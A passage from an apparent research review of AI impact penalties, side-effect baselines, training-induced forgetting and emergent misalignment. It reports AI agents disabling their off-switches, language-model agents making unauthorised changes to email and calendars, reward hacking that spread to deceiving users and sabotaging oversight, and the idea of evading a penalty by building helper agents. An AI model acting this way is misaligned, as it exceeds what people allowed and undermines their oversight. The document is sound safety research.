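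*Attainable utility preservation*, introduced by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, considers goals instead of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(a) be the most the agent could still achieve on goal i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(∅) the most it could achieve after doing nothing for one step. The penalty for a is

λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(∅).

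If the agent could earn 10 points on each of two goals after doing nothing, and 8 and 11 after the action, the penalty is λ × 3/20. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so the penalty may lead the agent to protect what people want without knowing what that is. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise an agent could disable its off-switch without penalty, because staying on lets it achieve more of almost any goal.

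Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward the agent for staying able to carry out an unknown later task, which is to reach a randomly chosen state. This reward alone gives the agent a reason to take food away from someone who is about to eat it, because a later task might need the food. They therefore add an imaginary second agent that has done nothing so far, and the real agent gets credit for a later task only when both agents would have completed it. In a world without chance, this credit is the smaller of γᴺ and γᴺ′, where N and N′ are the numbers of steps the two agents need. If the person would have eaten the food had the agent done nothing, the second agent can't complete any task that needs it, so the real agent gains nothing by taking it away. They prove that in a world without chance, no behaviour earns more of this credit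 than doing nothing, and they leave a general result for worlds with chance to future work.

These last three measures protect the agent's options, but they don't necessarily keep each variable at its baseline. If the mill can refill the lake ten years after draining it, relative reachability with γ = 1 gives no penalty for draining it, even though the town has no water in the meantime.

### What to compare the world with

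Suppose a conveyor belt is carrying a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. If the penalty uses the starting state as its baseline, the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi can't be undone. In the same way, a mill manager penalised for every difference from the lake's starting depth of 8 metres would have a reason to stop the townspeople from raising their dam.

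Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose the belt is carrying a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a change. After collecting the reward, the agent can avoid further penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*.

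The *stepwise* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is then penalised for the rescue only once, and gains nothing by undoing it. But if it drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break whatever the agent does at later steps, so the breakage is never penalised. Researchers deal with this by predicting what would follow from the action and from doing nothing, so that the agent is penalised for the expected breakage when it lets go.

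The penalty doesn't always work. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open a door to leave the house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent receives the penalty for the expected breakage when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing more, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty.

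With relative reachability and some discounting, each baseline fails in one of these cases:

| Baseline | Sushi on its way to a customer | Vase rescued from the belt | Door that lets in the wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi | Keeps the vase safe | Closes the door |
| No action from the start | Leaves the sushi | Puts the vase back to break | Closes the door |
| No action from this step on | Leaves the sushi | Keeps the vase safe | Leaves the door open |

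Because of the door example, the 2020 paper recommends comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. But its experiments don't include the rescued vase, where this baseline failed in 2018. With γ = 1 and a penalty only for losses, the agent doesn't put the vase back on the belt, because taking it off is reversible and so incurs no penalty to offset.

The stepwise baseline also works badly with a squared penalty. If an agent lowers the lake by a metre in one step, the squared change is 10,000 cm², but if it takes 100 steps of 1 cm, the squared changes add up to only 100 cm². A penalty proportional to the change itself would be the same in both cases.

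Doing nothing can also be a poor default. If an agent driving along a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but designers would need a different default for every task.

### Tests in small grid worlds

Most of the early evidence comes from grids of a few squares. Krakovna and colleagues trained simple learning agents for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and measure, and repeated this 20 times. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. In the sushi world, adding a relative reachability penalty with the starting-state baseline lowered the score from 0.8 to 0. In the rescued-vase world, adding a discounted relative reachability penalty with the no-action-from-the-start baseline lowered it from 0.98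 to 0.

A third world did need a penalty, because the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where the agent can't get it out again. A slightly longer path avoids this. Agents with no penalty scored 0, while agents with either the relative reachability or the attainable utility penalty scored close to 1 with every baseline. Like Laidlaw and colleagues, the researchers chose the strength of each penalty based on true performance, so these results show the penalties at their best.

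Turner and colleagues tested agents in five grid worlds, where the agent could respectively push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, return a rescued vase to the belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a worker. Attainable utility preservation with the stepwise baseline led to the best outcome in all five, while an ordinary learning agent did so in two. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent stopped the pallet and disabled its off-switch. With no action from the start as the baseline, it put the vase back on the belt. When only losses of ability were penalised, it disabled its off-switch. But the agents in these comparisons could predict the effects of their actions perfectly. A version that had to learn without such a model, and compared only single steps, also disabled its off-switch.

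The future-tasks method worked in every world where Krakovna and colleagues could compute it exactly. In their largest world, which had three boxes and three coins, the exact method ran out of memory. An agent using a neural-network approximation caused 1.04 side effects per episode there, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns points for tasks such as creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. It gets no points for preserving green cells, and can disturb some patterns just by coming near them. *SafeLife 1.0* warned that impact measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

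Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli's *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tested attainable utility preservation in this world, which has billions of states. They used a single auxiliary goal that they didn't design around the green cells. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw during random exploration into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number large. They scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with the pattern that would have developed without the agent.

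The results below compare agents trained with the penalty to agents trained by the same algorithm without it:

| Task | Side effects with the penalty | Points earned with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% as many | More |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% as many | Fewer |
| Create grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% as many | 11% more |
| Remove red cells | About 75% as many | About the same |

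A penalty can't improve an agent that already plays perfectly, so the increase in points is surprising. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty helped the agents learn faster.

They also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. It caused less damage than the attainable utility penalty in two of the three tasks without random cells, but earned fewer points. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent was penalised for changes it hadn't caused. It wandered erratically and usually earned no points.

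These agents faced the same environments in testing as in training. In further trials of the first task, side effects tended to increase as the researchers trained agents on more environments. Even so, agents trained under the worst settings with the penalty did less damage than agents trained without it.

### Language-model agents that make changes nobody requested

More recent agents send emails and edit calendars. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks. Each task has a list of the changes the request authorises, and a program checks the agent's actions for any others. For instance, an agent asked to cancel one meeting might cancel the whole series, or one asked to reply to a customer might also comment on an internal ticket.

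The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two emails of that name. The agents had been told to ask in such cases, and the program counted any change they made before asking as unauthorised. On the other tasks the rate was 8.4%. Of the runs that completed one of these clearer tasks, 4.1% also made an unauthorised change, so an evaluator who looked only at the result would have counted them as full successes.

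Agents made unauthorised changes in 22.1% of runs when the requested item belonged to a series or thread, in 21.0% when related records existed in another program, and in 9.4% when the item stood largely alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 5.5% of runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9%, though they completed similar shares of the tasks (85.6% and 90.5%).

None of these agents had an impact penalty, so the study shows the size of the problem but doesn't test this solution. It did test a written policy of asking for confirmation, with three models on 115 tasks. Unauthorised changes fell by between 52% and 71%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, by between 13 and 17 percentage points.

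A list of authorised changes also avoids having to choose a baseline for what would have happened without the agent. But someone has to write the list for each kind of task, and people don't always agree on what it should contain. Three human judges reached a clear majority on 78 of the changes they reviewed and agreed with the program on 72 of those, but they were split on others. If only changes visible outside the organisation count, the overall rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%.

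### Who decides which changes count?

Any action changes something, so a penalty has to weight some changes more heavily than others. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) says it is hard to define a measure of side effects that applies in many settings.

Averaging over all possible states doesn't avoid the choice, because the result depends on how the designer describes the states. Suppose a room contains one vase, which is either intact or broken. With γ = 1, breaking it makes one of the two states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. If the designer instead distinguishes 99 arrangements of the shards, and the agent can rearrange them, breaking the vase makes only one state in 100 unreachable and the penalty falls to 0.01. Thorstad's objection to counting states in Dreamland applies here too.

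Armstrong and Levinstein reply that no single variable has to be important or precisely defined. With enough varied quantities, a powerful agent could hardly transform the world without disturbing some of them. Turner and colleagues reply that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others. They report that five random goals were enough to prevent side effects in a grid world. This is encouraging, but the choice of goal still mattered in SafeLife. When Turner and colleagues replaced the compressed number with a random combination of what the agent saw, side effects fell by 48% in the task with random yellow cells but only slightly or not at all in the others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from people how much weight each state should have, which would reintroduce human judgement.

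### Between too weak and too strong

A strong enough penalty stops useful work as well as damage. In the grid worlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, after which the agent could make no progress on any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing was therefore λ, and agents with λ above 1 never finished. In SafeLife, the agents with the strongest penalties stopped moving.

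There may be no setting in between that allows useful work and prevents every side effect. Suppose the recommender starts at (1, 7, 5, 5) for revenue, quality, diversity and well-being, and pays the same penalty for each point of change in any of the four. An extra point of revenue uses the budget freed by cutting 0.2 points of diversity, so it gains 1 and costs 1.2 times the penalty rate. At any rate of 5/6 or more, the recommender does nothing. At lower rates, it always cuts diversity and well-being:

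| Penalty per point of change | Final state | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (1, 7, 5, 5) | 18 |
| 0.8 | (1.24, 7, 4.97, 4.97) | 18.19 |
| 0.5 | (4.12, 7, 4.12, 4.12) | 19.37 |
| 0.2 | (6.73, 7, 1.68, 1.68) | 17.10 |

A moderate penalty still leaves people better off than at the start, even though it doesn't hold the omitted attributes in place.

One obvious way to set the penalty is to start with a very strong one and weaken it until the agent does something useful. Turner and colleagues think this would reduce the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. Armstrong and Levinstein are less confident, because a designer might weaken the penalty a million times with no effect and then go straight past the safe range on the next step. The recommender changes gradually as its penalty falls, but a more capable agent might suddenly find a plan with a large effect worthwhile.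 They add that a safe range may not exist, since even the news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy or later AI research. One of their remedies is to exempt a particular output, such as a message, from the penalty. The agent can then do useful work through the message, but the penalty no longer makes the message safe.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to any scoring function and adjusts λ while the agent is working, so designers would not have to guess it in advance. It uses conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for keeping error rates near a chosen level, to guarantee a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. But the guarantee doesn't limit how bad those outcomes are, so it gives little protection against a single irreversible disaster.

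### Changes made through other agents

An agent might also avoid a penalty by having another agent do the damage. Attainable utility measures what the first agent itself could achieve. In principle, that agent could build a helper that made large changes to the world without changing the first agent's abilities. Predicting the helper's future actions doesn't solve this if the measure still covers only the first agent's abilities.

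Armstrong and Levinstein's measures are better protected because they compare whole worlds with and without the AI. If the helper would not have existed without the AI, everything the helper does counts as the AI's impact. But this requires the AI to predict the helper's effects honestly and accurately. They also worry that an agent able to modify itself could change the part that makes these predictions, and so change what the penalty measures.

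Several agents can also have a large combined effect even if each has only a small one. If each mill may lower the lake by 5 cm, 100 mills can lower it by 5 metres. Armstrong and Levinstein use a similar effect on purpose. In their example, two AIs each work out one coordinate for aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid, and each optimises only for worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each AI counts its own impact as low. In reality both are on, and the laser deflects the asteroid.

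Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI in a series indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, so that their combined impact doesn't become large by accident. They describe this as a patch for one known problem, and point out that people stop patching when they can no longer think of reasons why the system is unsafe, which may be before it is safe.

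## Training a model on one narrow task: what happens to its other behaviour

An impact penalty adds a preference for the status quo to the objective, but some search methods have a built-in tendency to stay close to it. Suppose the task is to maximise x₁, and x₁ and x₂ can each take any value from 0 to 1. Every point with x₁ = 1 is equally good, so the final value of x₂ depends on the search method.

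- The simplex method moves between corners of the permitted region, so it returns x₂ = 0 or x₂ = 1.
- An interior-point method adds a penalty for being close to any limit and gradually removes it. The penalty is symmetric here, so the method returns x₂ = 0.5.
- Gradient ascent takes small steps in the direction in which the score rises fastest. That direction never involves x₂, so x₂ stays where it started.

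The interior-point answer also depends on how the problem is written. With the usual logarithmic penalty, listing the limit x₂ ≤ 1 twice moves the answer from 1/2 to 1/3, although the permitted region is the same. Developers train neural networks with versions of gradient descent, which is gradient ascent on the negative of the error, so it matters how far this method keeps other things near their starting values.

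### Gradient descent ends at the nearest solution

Suppose a program adjusts three parameters to minimise the loss (x₁ + x₂ − 2)², starting from (2, −2, 5). The gradient of this loss is

2(x₁ + x₂ − 2) × (1, 1, 0),

so every step changes x₁ and x₂ by the same amount and leaves x₃ alone. The difference x₁ − x₂ therefore stays at 4. The loss reaches zero when x₁ + x₂ = 2, which gives (3, −1, 5).

The solution (3, −1, 5) is the closest one to the starting point. The program has moved by (1, 1, 0), a distance of √2. Any other solution has the same x₁ + x₂, so it differs from (3, −1, 5) by some (v, −v, u). That difference is at right angles to (1, 1, 0), so by Pythagoras the squared distance from the start is 2 + 2v² + u², which is more than 2.

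In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) give the same argument for any linear model with more parameters than data points. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the data points, so the total change in the parameters is too. Any two solutions that fit the data perfectly make the same prediction for every data point, so the difference between them is at right angles to every data point, and therefore to the total change. So if gradient descent reaches a perfect solution, it reaches the one nearest its starting point. This holds for any step size, and even if each step uses only a random part of the data.

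They extend this result to mirror descent, which measures distance in other ways. The user chooses a bowl-shaped function ψ, called the potential, and each step of size η changes the gradient of ψ instead of the parameters themselves:

∇ψ(new x) = ∇ψ(old x) − η∇L,

where L is the loss. If mirror descent reaches a solution, it is the one with the smallest value of

ψ(x) − ψ(x₀) − ∇ψ(x₀)·(x − x₀),

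where x₀ is the start. When ψ is half the sum of squares, this is half the squared distance, and the method is ordinary gradient descent. When ψ is the sum of x ln x − x, each step multiplies the parameters instead of adding to them. To solve x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 from (1, 1), gradient descent ends at (0.6, 0.2) and the multiplying version at (0.5, 0.25).

Neither method would change a third parameter that isn't in the loss, but some potentials link the parameters. For example, one potential makes each push on x₁ also move x₃ by half as much. With this potential, the program starts at (2, −2, 5) and ends at (3, −1, 5.5). The breeder's equation R = Gβ has the same form, with genetic covariances in place of the links.

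The nearest-solution result also has limits within linear models. Gunasekar and colleagues show that natural gradient descent, a relative of mirror descent, can reach different solutions with different step sizes. The usual classification loss has no minimum at any finite point, so the parameters keep growing, and their direction eventually depends on the data rather than the starting point. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss would still stay at 5, but it would become smaller and smaller relative to the others.

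Two common additions to training do change x₃. One is weight decay, which penalises large parameters. If the program adds 0.01 × (x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) to the loss and uses a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies x₃ by 0.998, so x₃ halves about every 350 steps and the program ends near (1, 1, 0) from any starting point. The other is random noise in every parameter. If each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the average of x₃ across runs stays at 5, but its standard deviation grows to 1 after 10,000 steps. The frequency of a neutral gene also spreads out over time while its mean stays constant.

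### Why keeping parameters doesn't keep behaviour

People care about what a model does, and in a neural network one parameter affects many behaviours. Suppose the model's answer on the new task is x₁ + x₂, as before, and its answer on an old task is x₁ + x₃. Training on the new task raises x₁ from 2 to 3 and leaves x₃ at 5, so the answer on the old task changes from 7 to 8.

The nearest solution to the new task that keeps the old answer at 7 is about (2.67, −0.67, 4.33), which is 1.63 from the start. Gradient descent on the new task alone goes to (3, −1, 5) instead, because that is only 1.41 away. The solution that preserves the old answer has a lower x₃, the one parameter that the new task doesn't involve. If the old task's answer were x₁ − x₂, it would stay the same even though both parameters change.

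Real networks share components in this way. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites Li and Subramani, who found substantial overlap between the parts of a network that perform different tasks. A model's behaviour can even change while every parameter stays the same. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes models that give harmful answers to unrelated questions after reading narrow examples of bad answers in their prompt.

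Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that training on an unrelated task can interfere with safety training. In a model with a billion parameters, a random change has almost no overlap with any particular hundred directions. They consider this false reassurance because real updates aren't random, and an update that starts at right angles to the sensitive directions can turn towards them.

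A two-parameter example shows how training on one narrow task can affect other behaviour. Suppose training raises the score x + cxy from the point (0, 0), and safe behaviour depends only on y, with a harm of λy²/2. The first step changes only x. Once x has grown, raising y also raises the score, at a rate of cx, so training starts to change y too. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2, so the harm is about λc²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16, so a developer who checked only the first few steps would see almost none of it.

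Springer and colleagues prove that harm grows at least this fast, early in training, if three conditions hold: the sensitive directions are few and sharply curved, the first updates don't move the model along them, and the curvature of the new task bends later updates towards them. They call the result inevitable, but it depends on these conditions, and the third is impractical to measure in a large model. They trained two small language models on seven datasets, and harmfulness rose every time, even with benign data. The overlap between the final change in weights and the sensitive directions was mostly higher for the more harmful datasets when they updated all the weights, but it was a poor indicator of harmfulness when they trained small add-on adapters instead. An overlap at the end of training also doesn't show that curvature caused it.

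*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports a similar loss of safety even in models trained without examples that directly conflicted with safety. Its explanation is that the model still internally represents unsafe requests as unsafe, but its later layers no longer turn that representation into a refusal.

### Why reinforcement learning can forget less

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared how much each method damages abilities that the new task doesn't test.

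Researchers used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train a language model with 3 billion parameters on maths, science questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They tried many training settings for each method, then compared models that did equally well on the new task. To measure changes in old abilities, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers. These abilities hardly changed after reinforcement learning, but fell substantially under supervised fine-tuning as performance on the new task rose. The reinforcement learning had no explicit KL penalty, so such a penalty can't explain the difference.

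To study the reason, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task with many equally good solutions. A network is given a picture of a digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct answers to a picture of a 4. Suppose the original network gives each even digit a probability of 16% for this picture and each odd digit 4%. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives each even digit 20%. The resulting network is always right, and its KL divergence from the original is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. If a teacher instead labels every even picture "0", a network that learns this perfectly is also always right, but its KL divergence is ln(1/0.16), or 1.83.

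Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the solution with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. If the model can represent every distribution, the result is a quantiliser whose q is the share of answers the original model gets right. Any feature that is independent of correctness therefore keeps its average on that task. Supervised fine-tuning also copies other typical features of the example answers. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee it.

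In the digit experiment, the network had also learned to recognise pictures of clothes. The researchers measured how well various kinds of change predicted the loss of that ability. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for:

| Change during training on digits | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the original network's answers | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, averaged over the new network's answers | 0.93 |
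| Size of the change in weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of the change in internal activity (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Distance in parameters, which gradient descent keeps small in linear models, was therefore a poor predictor of forgetting. For the language models, the first measure had an R² of 0.71. The theorem uses a slightly different version of the best predictor, one averaged over the new network's answers.

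The most convincing test separated the effect of KL divergence from that of the training method. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would move the digit network least, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot less than it did after reinforcement learning. So forgetting depended on the solution the network moved to, and reinforcement learning was one way of finding one close to the original network.

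Later work supports this reading more than the idea that a model is safe as long as it learns from its own answers. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) examines a method in which a model writes its own answers but learns to imitate a copy of itself that has extra information. The copy need not be close to the original model, and the analysis predicts additional forgetting. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compares ways of training one model to imitate another. At the same learning rate, models that learned from their own answers forgot more in nearly every comparison, but the learning rate mattered more than which model wrote the answers. With one common training objective, a low rate gave top performance on the new task with no loss of earlier abilities.

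*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that robot models trained by reinforcement learning on one task after another forgot little, and that replacing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning caused forgetting. But reinforcement learning was one of several parts of the method, and removing any of them caused forgetting.

Oddly, a measurement on the new task predicts what happens on old ones, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism for this. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on forgetting that uses the KL divergence on inputs from the *old* task, and points out that staying close to the original model on the new task helps only if the two tasks' inputs are similar enough. In the three-parameter example, if the answer to an old task were 1,000x₁ + x₃, a small change in x₁ could change that answer greatly.

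The evidence on model size is mixed. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that safety and helpfulness fell as fine-tuning on maths moved models further from where they started, but that larger models lost less. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the trade-off between new and old abilities under supervised fine-tuning was the same at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

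### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and also found it in models trained on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct code or advice in the same subjects didn't have this effect.

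Mixed datasets also caused mild misalignment, which appeared when a quarter of the answers in a health advice dataset were wrong and when three-quarters of the examples in a code dataset were insecure. A tiny change to the network can also be enough. Wang and colleagues describe experiments in which other researchers caused the effect with a minimal adapter on a single weight matrix. Those researchers also made a 14-billion-parameter model give misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent.

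Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, and it became misaligned on unrelated questions as well. The effect was stronger in a version that had never had safety training, a difference they didn't see with supervised fine-tuning. This makes sense if reinforcement learning reweights what a model already does, because its starting behaviour then matters more.

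Results for reward hacking (earning reward by cheating on a task) are less uniform. Li and colleagues, discussed below, cite a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with reward hacking led to emergent misalignment. The model that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it deceived users more and sabotaged oversight more often. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that reward hacking generalises widely beyond the task where a model learns it.

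### Why bad code comes with bad advice

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into many separate features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better.

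They suggest that the model learns many such characters from its original training text. A toxic character is more likely to write insecure code, so strengthening the character is one way to fit the new data, but this also brings out everything else the character would say. This resembles pleiotropy in farm animals, with the character in place of the gene. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and they traced the features to web pages with stories about villains and domination.

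Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They fine-tuned six models on four kinds of bad data, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 ordinary prompts to which a harmful answer was possible. For each prompt, they measured the distance between the original model's internal representation and the average of the training data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models simply told to play an evil character showed no such pattern.

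The correlation is impressive because Li and colleagues measured the distances before fine-tuning. But it is partly inflated, because they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the network layer with the best result. In three of the four datasets, closer prompts were also more open-ended, which could explain some of the effect.

They also rewrote bad medical advice and a dataset of unpopular tastes as computer code without changing the content. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The internal directions that separated misaligned from normal answers were similar in the models trained on medical and financial advice (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but unrelated in those trained on medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it worse.

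This is strong evidence against the idea that a single "evil" feature explains every case. It conflicts less with Wang and colleagues' account, because they found ten features that influence misalignment, and the insecure-code model had the most unusual combination of them. The features may explain what spreads, and the distance where it spreads to.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues used a KL penalty to find narrower fine-tuning directions that avoid the broad misalignment. Ordinary training seems not to find them. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, and none gave a clearly better-behaved model at the same training loss. In most of their other runs, too, the better a model fitted the bad data, the more misaligned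 it became. They cite Soligo and colleagues' finding that the general solution is easier to reach and more stable than the narrow one. The three-parameter model behaved the same way, since keeping the old answer at 7 meant going further than the new task required.

### How easily the changes reverse

Wang and colleagues had a model that became misaligned after training on insecure code. When they trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. A similar amount of good health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced the rate to 0.5%. The model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the health advice mainly suppressed the spread of misalignment to other subjects.

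Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found this kind of recovery less reliable. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first the model recovered within 40 good examples and then resisted a second round of bad ones. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. They tested one base model, mainly on one kind of advice, so this doesn't overturn the OpenAI result, but it shows that a feature nobody meant to train on, such as length, can determine the outcome.

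### What separates the cases

Reinforcement learning left other abilities almost unchanged in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments but made a model broadly malicious in Wang and colleagues'. The main difference was probably which answers were rewarded. Selecting answers also shifts the average of any trait associated with them, as selective breeding does in a herd. Correct answers to a maths problem are no more malicious than incorrect ones, but harmful answers to a health question are likely to come from parts of the model that also produce other harmful answers. A small KL divergence limits the shift on the training task, but even a modest shift towards malice may be enough to produce malicious answers to unrelated questions.

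How close the other behaviour is to the training data and how hard the developer trains also matter. A low learning rate protected earlier abilities in the imitation experiments, and Li and colleagues found the least harm on prompts far from the bad examples. But neither guarantees protection. Even training on benign examples unrelated to safety made models more willing to answer harmful requests.

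Some of the apparent contrast arises because the studies measured different things. Shenfeld and colleagues tested knowledge, reasoning and skill, which could miss a change in how a model treats people. Refusing harmful requests and giving decent answers to harmless ones are also separate behaviours. Rao and colleagues' misaligned models gave bad answers to innocent questions but showed no strong change on a standard test of harmful requests. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, Wang and colleagues' models scored zero for misalignment, although the feature for toxic characters had already become more active.
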